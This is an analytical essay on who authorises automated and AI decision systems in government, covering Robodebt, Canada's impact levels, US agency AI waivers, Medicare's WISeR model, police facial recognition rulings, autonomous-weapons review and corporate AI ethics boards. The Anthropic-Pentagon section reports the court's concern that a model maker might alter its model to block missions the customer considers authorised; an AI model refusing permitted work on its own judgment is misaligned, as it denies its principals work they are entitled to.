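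Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023. She called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why a proposal that had needed legislation in February no longer needed it in March.

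Morrison rejected the findings against him and said he had relied on what his department gave him. While the scheme was running, its defenders had argued that governments of both parties had used averages. Officials had done so before, but on a much smaller scale and with more checking. The defenders had also argued that recipients had every chance to correct the figures, but in doing so they assumed that a person without payslips owed the money.

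The commission's evidence led to new claims, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Legal reform has been slower. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government, with plain explanations, a clear route to review, and a body to audit the systems. The government accepted this, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to the Privacy Act will require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially assist.

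### Arkansas and the missing notice

The question of legality took four years to reach a court in Australia. Home care recipients in Arkansas reached court sooner by objecting to procedure. The state's human services department had replaced nurses' assessments with a formula, which cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32.

State law required the department to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. The department's published notice about its new assessments did not explain that a formula would set each person's hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued, and in May 2018 a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the formula until it properly adopted a rule. The department tried to bring the system back by emergency rule, and Griffen blocked that too.

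Officials defended the formula as more consistent than nurses, who could give different hours to people with similar needs. They may have been right, but the court did not decide that question. It ruled only that the department had to inform the public before adopting the formula. The department later adopted a different assessment system through the ordinary procedure, so the case delayed the change and gave recipients a say in it, but did not permanently return the decision to nurses.

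It is harder to tell when this duty applies to a model that advises officials. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an unemployment agency that uses an algorithm to determine eligibility. If the algorithm binds officials deciding claims, it may count as a rule that requires public notice and comment under federal law. If it only advises them, the agency can keep it as internal guidance and change it without telling anyone. Agencies therefore have the same reason as courts to prefer advice to binding rules.

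Haim nonetheless doubts that legislatures and courts can do much to improve these systems. Legislators can't predict which safeguards will work, and judges see isolated cases when the faults are systemic. Repeated lawsuits and reforms failed to fix disability decisions at the US Social Security Administration, while internal quality control sometimes did better. This is a good argument for strong internal rules, and both Canada and the US have written some.

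### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's rules took effect in 2019, while Robodebt was still running. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, issued them under the Financial Administration Act, which gives it general power over administrative policy. Parliament did not vote on the rules, and they don't allow a department to automate where its own statutes don't permit it.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, publish the results before a system goes into production, and update them when the system's function or scope changes. The assessment is a questionnaire, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the answers into a percentage score that places the project at one of four impact levels. The score reflects the system's effect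 on people's rights, health and economic interests, how long that effect lasts, and whether it is reversible.

| Level | Likely effect | Outside expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Not required | The system may make it | No special approval |
| II | Moderate and short-lived | At least one expert | The system may make it | No special approval |
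| III | High and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human must make it | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | Wider review | A human must make it | The Treasury Board |

In Canada, ministers must approve the most serious automated decision systems themselves. *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, draft guidance from the Government of Canada, describes this approval as "specific authority from Treasury Board". The requirement leaves the decision to elected officials, but they meet in private and belong to the government that wants the system.

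The directive applies to systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid it by having an official sign off on the system's output. The directive also covers systems built on fixed rules, so a Canadian scheme like Robodebt would have needed an assessment.

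It is less clear whether the assessment would have stopped it. The draft guidance tells departments to consult their lawyers, but the Australian departments did so. Publishing an assessment would have helped only if it disclosed the use of averages. The officials filling in the questionnaire would presumably have been the same ones who left averaging out of a Cabinet paper, and they might have left it out again.

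### The American budget office memorandum

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for American agencies. In April 2025, its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. It apparently remains in force, since the Department of Homeland Security drew on it when revising its policy in autumn 2026.

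The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance of this kind, and a later statute requires agencies to list their uses of AI. Neither statute authorizes an agency to use AI for any particular decision, and the memorandum creates no rights that a member of the public could enforce.

Each agency must have a chief AI officer, and large agencies must also have an AI governance board. The agency's second-in-command chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Its members include lawyers and privacy and civil rights staff. But the board need not approve each system. The memorandum tells agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of a use of AI. It encourages agencies to choose officials who are responsible for the programme's results, so whoever accepts the risk is likely to need the system to succeed.

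Stricter requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Such a system is high-impact even if a human oversees it. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud and allocating care in public health insurance. This presumption would cover uses B and C in the imaginary disability agency, but it might not cover the file summaries of use A if officials still read the file.

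For high-impact AI, the agency must:

- test the system before using it;
- complete an impact assessment, which an official who did not help develop the system reviews;
- monitor the system once it is running;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- offer affected people human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

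Agencies had to stop any high-impact use that didn't meet these minimum practices by 3 April 2026. However, OMB's AI requirements exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. They would not have covered Robodebt, and a US federal agency could avoid them by running a similar scheme on such a system.

### Exemptions that agencies grant themselves

An agency can avoid the minimum practices in three ways: deciding that a use is not high-impact after all, calling it a pilot, or waiving the requirement.

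Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts another 110 that OMB's list presumed to be high-impact. Agencies decided these were not, often because they judged that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether AI was part of a decision than whether it was a principal basis. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded since the previous year, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department.

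Some reclassifications are reasonable. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Energy Department moved two Microsoft office assistants out of the high-impact category just before the deadline. The deadline also had some effect. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact systems and withdrew four others from use or retired them. The Labor Department reported that it had paused or ended every noncompliant use.

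Other agencies disclosed much less. Brookings found that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. An unofficial tabulation of the same data, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, found that agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. The 445 include systems that weren't yet running, and an agency that left the field blank may still offer appeals.

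Waivers seem to be rare so far. A chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver each year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. FedScoop found that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that the department didn't class as high-impact. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) reports that Labor's compliance plan anticipated no waivers and that Homeland Security had not disclosed whether it had any. These scattered reports don't give a reliable total. Langevin considers the waiver test looser than the Biden administration's, though the earlier memorandum used nearly the same words.

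Waivers are a problem because the chief AI officer, who grants them, is responsible under the memorandum for promoting the agency's use of AI as well as for its safeguards. Homeland Security's revised directive goes further. It lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including outright prohibitions such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objected that the directive requires no independent review of a waiver, no notice to Congress and no expiry date. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the department, replied that its use of AI remains subject to governance and reporting requirements.

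The exemption for pilots is new in M-25-21. A pilot must have "limited scale and duration", but OMB sets no maximum for either. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and people should be able to opt out "when possible".

### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Doctors have rarely needed advance approval to treat patients under traditional Medicare. Since 1 January 2026, however, patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed it for more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections for back pain. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls this the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Six private companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI.

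No Act of Congress mentions WISeR. CMS relied on the general power of its Innovation Center, which Lathrop GPM's *Time to Wise Up* traces to the Affordable Care Act. That law lets the government test new ways of paying for care that may cut spending while preserving or improving quality, and waive many Medicare rules to do so. It also bars courts from reviewing which payment models the government tests and how it designs them. Congress gave CMS this broad permission to experiment well before anyone proposed having AI companies screen requests for treatment, and it removed one of the main checks on how CMS uses that permission.

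The way CMS pays the companies has drawn the most criticism. They receive a share of the savings from care that Medicare doesn't pay for. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that the companies' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A vendor that earns more when requests are refused is a more serious problem than an ordinary software supplier, which earns the same either way.

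CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Both safeguards help, but the clinician works within a process that earns money from denials, and the penalty has no effect when a patient gives up or a doctor doesn't pursue an appeal.

Members of Congress objected from the beginning. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee backed an amendment to deny the model funding, but the model started on schedule. In June 2026 Democrats wrote to CMS to demand more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). There was also a dispute over whether the notice CMS had used to launch the model counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. If it did, CMS had to submit it to Congress, which could then vote to overturn it. The GAO gave an opinion on the question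 in May 2026, more than four months after patients had begun to need approval, and Senator Ron Wyden had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the model's early months comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS to obtain in March. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the first thousand or so pages show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients. A second batch contains letters that CMS sent between January and March to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The group opposes the programme, but CMS wrote the letters itself. They also show that CMS, unlike the Australian departments, was checking on its contractors within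 weeks.

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar accounts from doctors and patients. Federal officials replied that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs.

The first independent measurements partly support the officials. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with others over the first six months, in a study published in JAMA in October 2026. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the programme did not change significantly, according to a summary of the study in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). The data were not limited to Medicare patients, so the effect on them may differ. Doctors generally regard the targeted procedures as low-value, but some patients benefit from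 them, and the figures don't show how many useful procedures patients gave up on after weeks of waiting.

CMS plans to run the model until the end of 2031, according to the American College of Physicians' article *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025). A mandatory programme that lasts six years in six states is large for a pilot. Under the Innovation Center's statute, the government can also make the model permanent and extend it to the whole country by regulation, without another vote, if it finds that doing so would reduce spending without reducing the quality of care, or improve quality without raising spending. The fall in procedures is good evidence on spending. To judge quality, CMS would need to follow the patients who went without treatment, and the companies that turned them down hold many of the records.

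## Police and military uses without specific legislation

Legislatures in Britain and the United States have mostly not approved police and military uses of AI before they began. The stakes are higher than at a benefits agency, which can take away someone's income, because police officers can stop and arrest people and armed forces can kill them. Police forces and defence officials have relied on general powers and internal policies, and a dispute that began in 2026 was partly about the terms of a supplier's contract.

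### Facial recognition in South Wales

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with pictures of people the police are looking for. The leading British case is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). South Wales Police used the technology about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people of no interest to the police. The software turned each face into a set of numbers and scored its similarity to the faces on a watchlist made for each deployment. If a score passed a threshold, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether colleagues should approach the person. The software deleted the data on unmatched faces almost immediately.

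Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the police's facial recognition cameras twice. The first time, in December 2017, the police had parked a camera van on a busy shopping street in Cardiff. Their watchlists contained more than 900 people, including every suspect in the force's area. The system found ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. The second time, in March 2018, Bridges was protesting outside a defence trade fair.

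No Act of Parliament mentioned the technology. The force relied on its common law power to obtain and store information for policing, and on a 1984 Act for the custody photographs that filled most of the watchlists. In 2019 a lower court held that these powers were enough. The common law power does not cover intrusive methods such as entering private property, but the court did not consider a camera in a public street intrusive in that sense. Bridges accepted this by the time of the appeal, so the Court of Appeal did not have to decide the point.

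Bridges won anyway, because the police needed more than a legal power. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and any interference with it must be "in accordance with the law". That requires published rules clear enough to stop whoever holds the power from using it as they please. The judges accepted that more intrusive measures need more precise rules, and they considered facial recognition more intrusive than police notes on a public protest but less intrusive than storing people's DNA. The technology was new and automated, and it took sensitive data from crowds of people the police had no reason to suspect.

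The force's documents left two gaps:

- **Who could be on a watchlist.** One document listed people wanted for offences, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". The last category could cover anyone who interested the police.
- **Where the cameras could go.** The force wrote that it had used them at all types of event, from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas. That described past practice and set no limit on future use.

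The court also found the force's data protection assessment deficient and, as Tomlinson notes in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty. The force had never checked, either itself or through an independent party, whether the software was biased by race or sex. But Bridges lost on proportionality because the effect on him had been very slight.

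The judges held that a police force's own policy can count as "law" for this purpose if the force publishes it. A British force that wanted the cameras could therefore fix the legal defect by writing a better policy, without new legislation from Parliament. The judges declined to say whether the missing rules should be national or local. The German Constitutional Court, by contrast, told legislators to set the essential limits on police data analysis themselves.

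Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* makes the case for relying on general powers by arguing that nobody would object if a force posted dozens of officers with perfect memories at a public event to look for 800 wanted people, and that a computer can do the same job more cheaply. The comparison explains why the police have the power, but the court demanded tighter rules because of the scale and automation involved, and no force has ever had enough officers to check 50 faces a second. When police stretch a general power to cover a new practice, each step resembles something they could already do, so nobody has to ask the legislature about the steps' combined effect. This is one of the most common failures in policing, and Friedman and Ponomarenko's public rules are meant to prevent it.

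### The Metropolitan Police case

London's Metropolitan Police rewrote its own facial recognition policy in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, had already sued the force. In February of that year, cameras near London Bridge had matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The force had decided to review its policy two months before he sued, and it asked the court to pause the case during the review. It later paid him a settlement. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the new policy.

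The claimants lost in April 2026. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy now allows deployments only in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be nearby. The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires a senior officer's authorization and an assessment of proportionality, including the risk of deterring protest. The claimants argued that the hotspot category let officers choose almost any busy part of London. The judges replied that the number of people passing is not a criterion, and that the "operational experience" officers must use to identify hotspots means the force's collective evidence, not one officer's hunch.

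This is a real improvement on the South Wales documents, but the ruling is limited in scope. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) record that the claimants accepted the force's power to use the technology and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. The judges also stressed that it was for others to decide whether the police ought to use it. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) observes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment* announced an appeal that would seek to reserve the cameras for the most serious cases.

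### Britain's promised law

For years the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, responded to calls for legislation by saying a "comprehensive" framework already existed, Computer Weekly has reported. But it opened a consultation in December 2025, and the King's Speech of May 2026 included a facial recognition framework in a planned Police Reform Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). In July the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told a parliamentary committee that the policy was still not settled and that she wanted a law flexible enough to keep up with the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

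The government responded on 4 November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the existing rules have become a "vast patchwork system". The new law would limit live facial recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules, and a statutory code would contain the details. The formal response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), promises "specific powers and obligations" for the bodies authorised to use such tools and extends the framework beyond the police to other public bodies.

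On 17 November William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was still waiting for ministers to introduce the bill. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks which safeguards will be in the Act and which in the code. Parliament would have less control over safeguards in the code, because a minister can usually revise a code more easily than an Act. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) recommends putting general rules, oversight and the main safeguards in the Act and leaving specific technologies to secondary instruments. *Government consultation on a new legal framework* (Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an independent regulator authorise high-risk uses in advance, so neither the police nor Parliament would decide on individual deployments of this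 kind.

Police are expanding their use of facial recognition cameras. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* reports that the number of facial recognition vans is to rise from 10 to 50. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police plans permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's main shopping street, in December 2026. Ministers can cite results from Croydon, in south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests in about six months and police reported 10.5% less crime than a year earlier. However, a comparison with one earlier year can't show that the cameras caused the fall. Any members of Parliament who would have refused the technology in 2017 will vote on it after forces have come to depend on it, much as Finland's legislators did with automated tax returns.

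### American councils that vote first

Some American cities and counties have reversed the order. Santa Clara County, in California, passed the first ordinance of this kind in 2016, and more than twenty local governments have followed, many of them using a model bill from the American Civil Liberties Union. The details vary, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. Before buying or borrowing a surveillance technology, or using an old one in a new way, the police write a report on its cost and its effect on civil liberties, and a policy on how they will use it.
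2. They publish both documents, and in some cities an advisory board of residents reviews them.
3. The elected council holds a public hearing and votes. Many ordinances let it approve only if the benefits outweigh the costs.
4. The police report each year on how they used the technology, and the council can change the terms or withdraw approval.

Most of the ordinances have an exception for emergencies, but the police must explain afterward what they did. New York City passed a weaker version in 2020 that requires the police to publish their policies but gives the council no vote on them.

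Councils sometimes refuse permission. San Francisco banned the city's own use of facial recognition in a 2019 ordinance, and several other cities did the same. In November 2022, under a California law that requires a local vote on military equipment, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. They reversed the decision a week later after public protests. If an internal police committee had made the first decision, the public might never have heard of it.

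Councils usually approve police surveillance proposals, although nobody seems to keep a national count. In 2023 San Diego's council approved cameras and licence-plate readers on streetlights even though the city's privacy board had recommended against them. Police departments may drop proposals they expect to lose, or accept limits before the hearing, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that the votes are a formality. But it does suggest that councils are unlikely to stop most surveillance. Voters don't always want them to, either. In 2024 San Franciscans passed a ballot measure that lets the police try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before the supervisors approve a policy.

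Officials evading the rules may be a bigger problem than the rules being lenient. A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed facial recognition only in searches for particular suspects in serious crimes and required reports to the council. The Washington Post revealed in 2025 that officers had received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years, and that the department had left this out of its reports. Denver's council voted down a longer contract for Flock licence-plate cameras in May 2025, but that October the mayor kept them running under a free extension that needed no vote. Executives can also be stricter than the law requires. In October 2026, the elected executive of Ulster County, in New York State, barred county agencies from deploying Flock cameras, according to Crow's Nest.

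An ordinance therefore has to cover use as well as purchase, including the use of other people's equipment, and someone outside the police has to be able to find out about that use. The New Orleans council had a rule but could not enforce it against a practice kept secret from the council.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal Defense Department directive, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each target. A commander might therefore satisfy it by deciding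 when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

Weapons also go through ordinary testing and legal review. Whether they need a further review by senior officials depends on what they do:

| Type of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| An operator selects the targets and the weapon only engages them | No |
| It defends a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack by engaging objects, under an operator's supervision | No |
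| It defends uncrewed vehicles by engaging objects, under an operator's supervision | No |
| It uses force that is neither lethal nor kinetic, such as jamming, against objects | No |
| It selects and engages targets by itself in any other way | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

Three officials must approve a weapon in the last row before development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive these officials' review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

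This is a strong design for an internal approval process. The reviewers are few, senior, identifiable and confirmed by the Senate, and they assess a weapon before the department has spent most of the money. But they all work for the institution that wants the weapon, and the department doesn't routinely publish what they have approved. The Secretary can also rewrite the directive without a vote. Congress has mostly just required that it be notified of changes to the directive and, under a later defence Act, receive periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators can respond to a report by objecting or cutting funding, but they have not decided which weapons the department may build.

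### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The lack of a statute became a practical problem in 2026, in a dispute between the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, the company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

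In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term, and the company refused. On the day the deadline expired, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it described as containing protections on the same two subjects. In early March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

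Amodei contended that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing from data brokers, often without a warrant, and a model can combine them into a picture of one person's life. A use might therefore be lawful and still amount to mass surveillance. Officials answered that they wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons controlled without a human, and that existing law and policy already governed both. They also argued that a contractor should not have a say in military operations, and that the armed forces can't rely on software whose maker may object to a mission.

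Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judge concluded the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it was considering further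 review.

The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. It doesn't decide whether the two limits were wise or who should set them. The Pentagon relied on an Act of Congress to exclude a supplier, though it is debatable whether legislators worried about compromised equipment meant the Act to cover a dispute over contract terms. Neither side could point to an Act that settled whether a model may choose human targets or search purchased data on millions of Americans.

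### Company, executive or Congress

The simplest argument for the company is that nobody has to sell a product for every purpose, and that the people who trained a model know its weaknesses. But contractual limits are easy to get around. They bind only one supplier, who can relax them in private, as Anthropic had already done in part, and the customer can buy from someone else. They can also be too strong. If every leading company refused the same use, a few unelected executives would have decided a question of national defence. Relying on contracts to set these limits is a failure whichever side one favours, because the public doesn't make the contracts and has no right to enforce them.

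The executive has a better democratic claim than a supplier because voters elect the President, who commands the armed forces and can be held responsible for a disaster in a way that a supplier can't. "Any lawful use" also sounds like deference to the legislature, since it makes the law the only limit. But the law contains few limits specific to AI, and the most relevant one is a directive that the Pentagon wrote itself. Because officials can revise or waive that directive, a promise to follow it constrains them little.

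Congress has the clearest constitutional claim to set the rules, with express powers to raise armies and to make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Its rules would apply to every supplier and outlast a change of Secretary. But Congress has not written Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It would restrict lethal autonomous weapons, domestic mass surveillance with AI, and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

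Congress has the strongest case for setting the limits that apply to everyone. Without a vote in Congress, a company can still refuse to sell, and the executive can still choose its suppliers and decide how to use a permitted system in a particular operation.

### Speed and secrecy

Police and military officials often respond to demands for prior legislation by saying that their opponents won't wait for it. The Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued in June 2026 that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", as quoted in AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Military officials can make the point more strongly, because a ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and in Ukraine both sides have changed their drones' software within weeks to defeat the other's jamming.

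A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond, which is a reason to let a defensive weapon fire by itself, but the navy chose that weapon years earlier, and a legislature could have approved the type then. The directive provides for senior officials to review a weapon before development begins, which presumes there is time to do so. Frequent software changes don't explain why Parliament could not have decided between 2017 and 2026 whether police may scan crowds. For emergencies, a statute could allow immediate use followed by a report, as the local ordinances do.

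Legislatures already pass public laws about secret activities, which weakens secrecy as a reason for having no legislation. British police need authority under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act to watch people covertly. The Court of Appeal pointed out in *Bridges* that openly scanning a crowd requires no such authorisation, so in this respect statute regulates open scanning less than covert surveillance. A police force may need to hide the names on a watchlist, and an army may need to hide how well a weapon performs, but neither has to hide the rules on who may authorise the use of these tools.

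Even a general rule can reveal something useful to an enemy, though. If an enemy knows that American weapons need a person's approval for each human target, it can jam the link to that person or attack faster than anyone can respond. Congress could put such details in a classified annex, as it does with parts of the intelligence budget. Legislators would still vote on the limits, but voters could not judge what their representatives had approved.

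## What company committees show about internal approval

Companies delegate much as governments do. Shareholders elect directors, who pass most of the work down to managers and committees. Some companies have set up committees to judge AI products, and members of those committees have been freer than civil servants to describe their work publicly.

### What a board may not pass down

In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, section 141(c) of the *General Corporation Law* lets a board give a committee of directors almost all of its authority. For companies formed since July 1996, there are two exceptions. A committee may not adopt, amend or repeal bylaws, and it may not approve, or recommend to shareholders, anything that legally requires a shareholder vote, such as a merger, apart from the election or removal of directors. Older companies have a longer list of exceptions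 unless their boards choose the shorter one. The longer list includes mergers, the sale of nearly all the company's property and its dissolution. Committees of these companies also need express permission to declare dividends or issue shares.

Neither list depends on how much harm a decision might do, or directly on how much it costs. A committee could approve a ten-billion-dollar factory or the release of a dangerous product, but it can't rewrite the rules under which the owners handed over control. Under the same principle, an internal body in the imaginary benefits agency could choose between two suppliers but couldn't change who may refuse a claim or how a claimant can appeal. Use C makes that kind of change because it lets software refuse claims by itself.

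The list protects investors, so it is a poor guide to much else. It gives no special place to decisions that injure people outside the company, which would come first under the German essentiality doctrine.

A committee under section 141(c) must consist of directors, so a panel of outside experts doesn't qualify. Of the four bodies below, only OpenAI's committee consists of directors.

| Body | Who chose its members | Power on paper |
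|---|---|---|
| Axon's AI ethics board | Axon | To give advice, with a promise that Axon would consult it |
| Google's external council on AI | Google | To give advice |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's deployment safety board | The two companies | To review and approve new models before deployment |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's own board | To make recommendations at first, and since September 2024 to halt releases |

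### Axon's drones and Google's nine-day council

Axon sells Tasers and body cameras to police. Barry Friedman, one of the two scholars who want police rules made in public and in advance, chaired its ethics board. The board had some influence. In 2019, for example, Axon took its advice not to put facial recognition in body cameras.

In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a pilot of Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. About a week later, Axon announced that it would develop the weapon for schools and other possible targets of mass shootings. The board had never evaluated that use, according to a report that the resigning members later published through the Policing Project, Friedman's centre at New York University. Friedman told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged"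 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board before announcing the plan, as its operating principles required.

Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon halted the project as they did so. Smith replied that they had left before the company could answer their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Friedman said Smith had been "jumping over the head of the board". Axon later bought a company that makes military drones.

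The members could advise Axon but not veto its decisions, and they had accepted this. In their resignation letter they wrote that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only". Their vote did not stop the announcement. The publicity around their resignation probably had more effect, but a committee can resign only once, and doing so left Axon without most of the people who had argued against the drone.

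Google announced its eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The council had never met, so it had never received anything to review.

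Google closed the council because of a dispute over who should sit on it, not to silence unwelcome advice, since the council had given none. Some of the employees' complaints may have been fair. But letting a company dissolve its committee at will is a weakness whatever the company's reason for doing so, because members have a motive to avoid the advice most likely to make the company abolish the committee.

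### The test in India

The deployment safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared had more authority than either of these, because the companies were supposed to get its approval before deploying a new model. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without that approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then acknowledged that Bing had run small tests using an early version of the model before the board reviewed them. It said the board later approved the tests.

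In this case, the company bypassed its own approval body. The harm may have been slight because the tests were small, but approval after a deployment has the same drawback as later ratification by a legislature.

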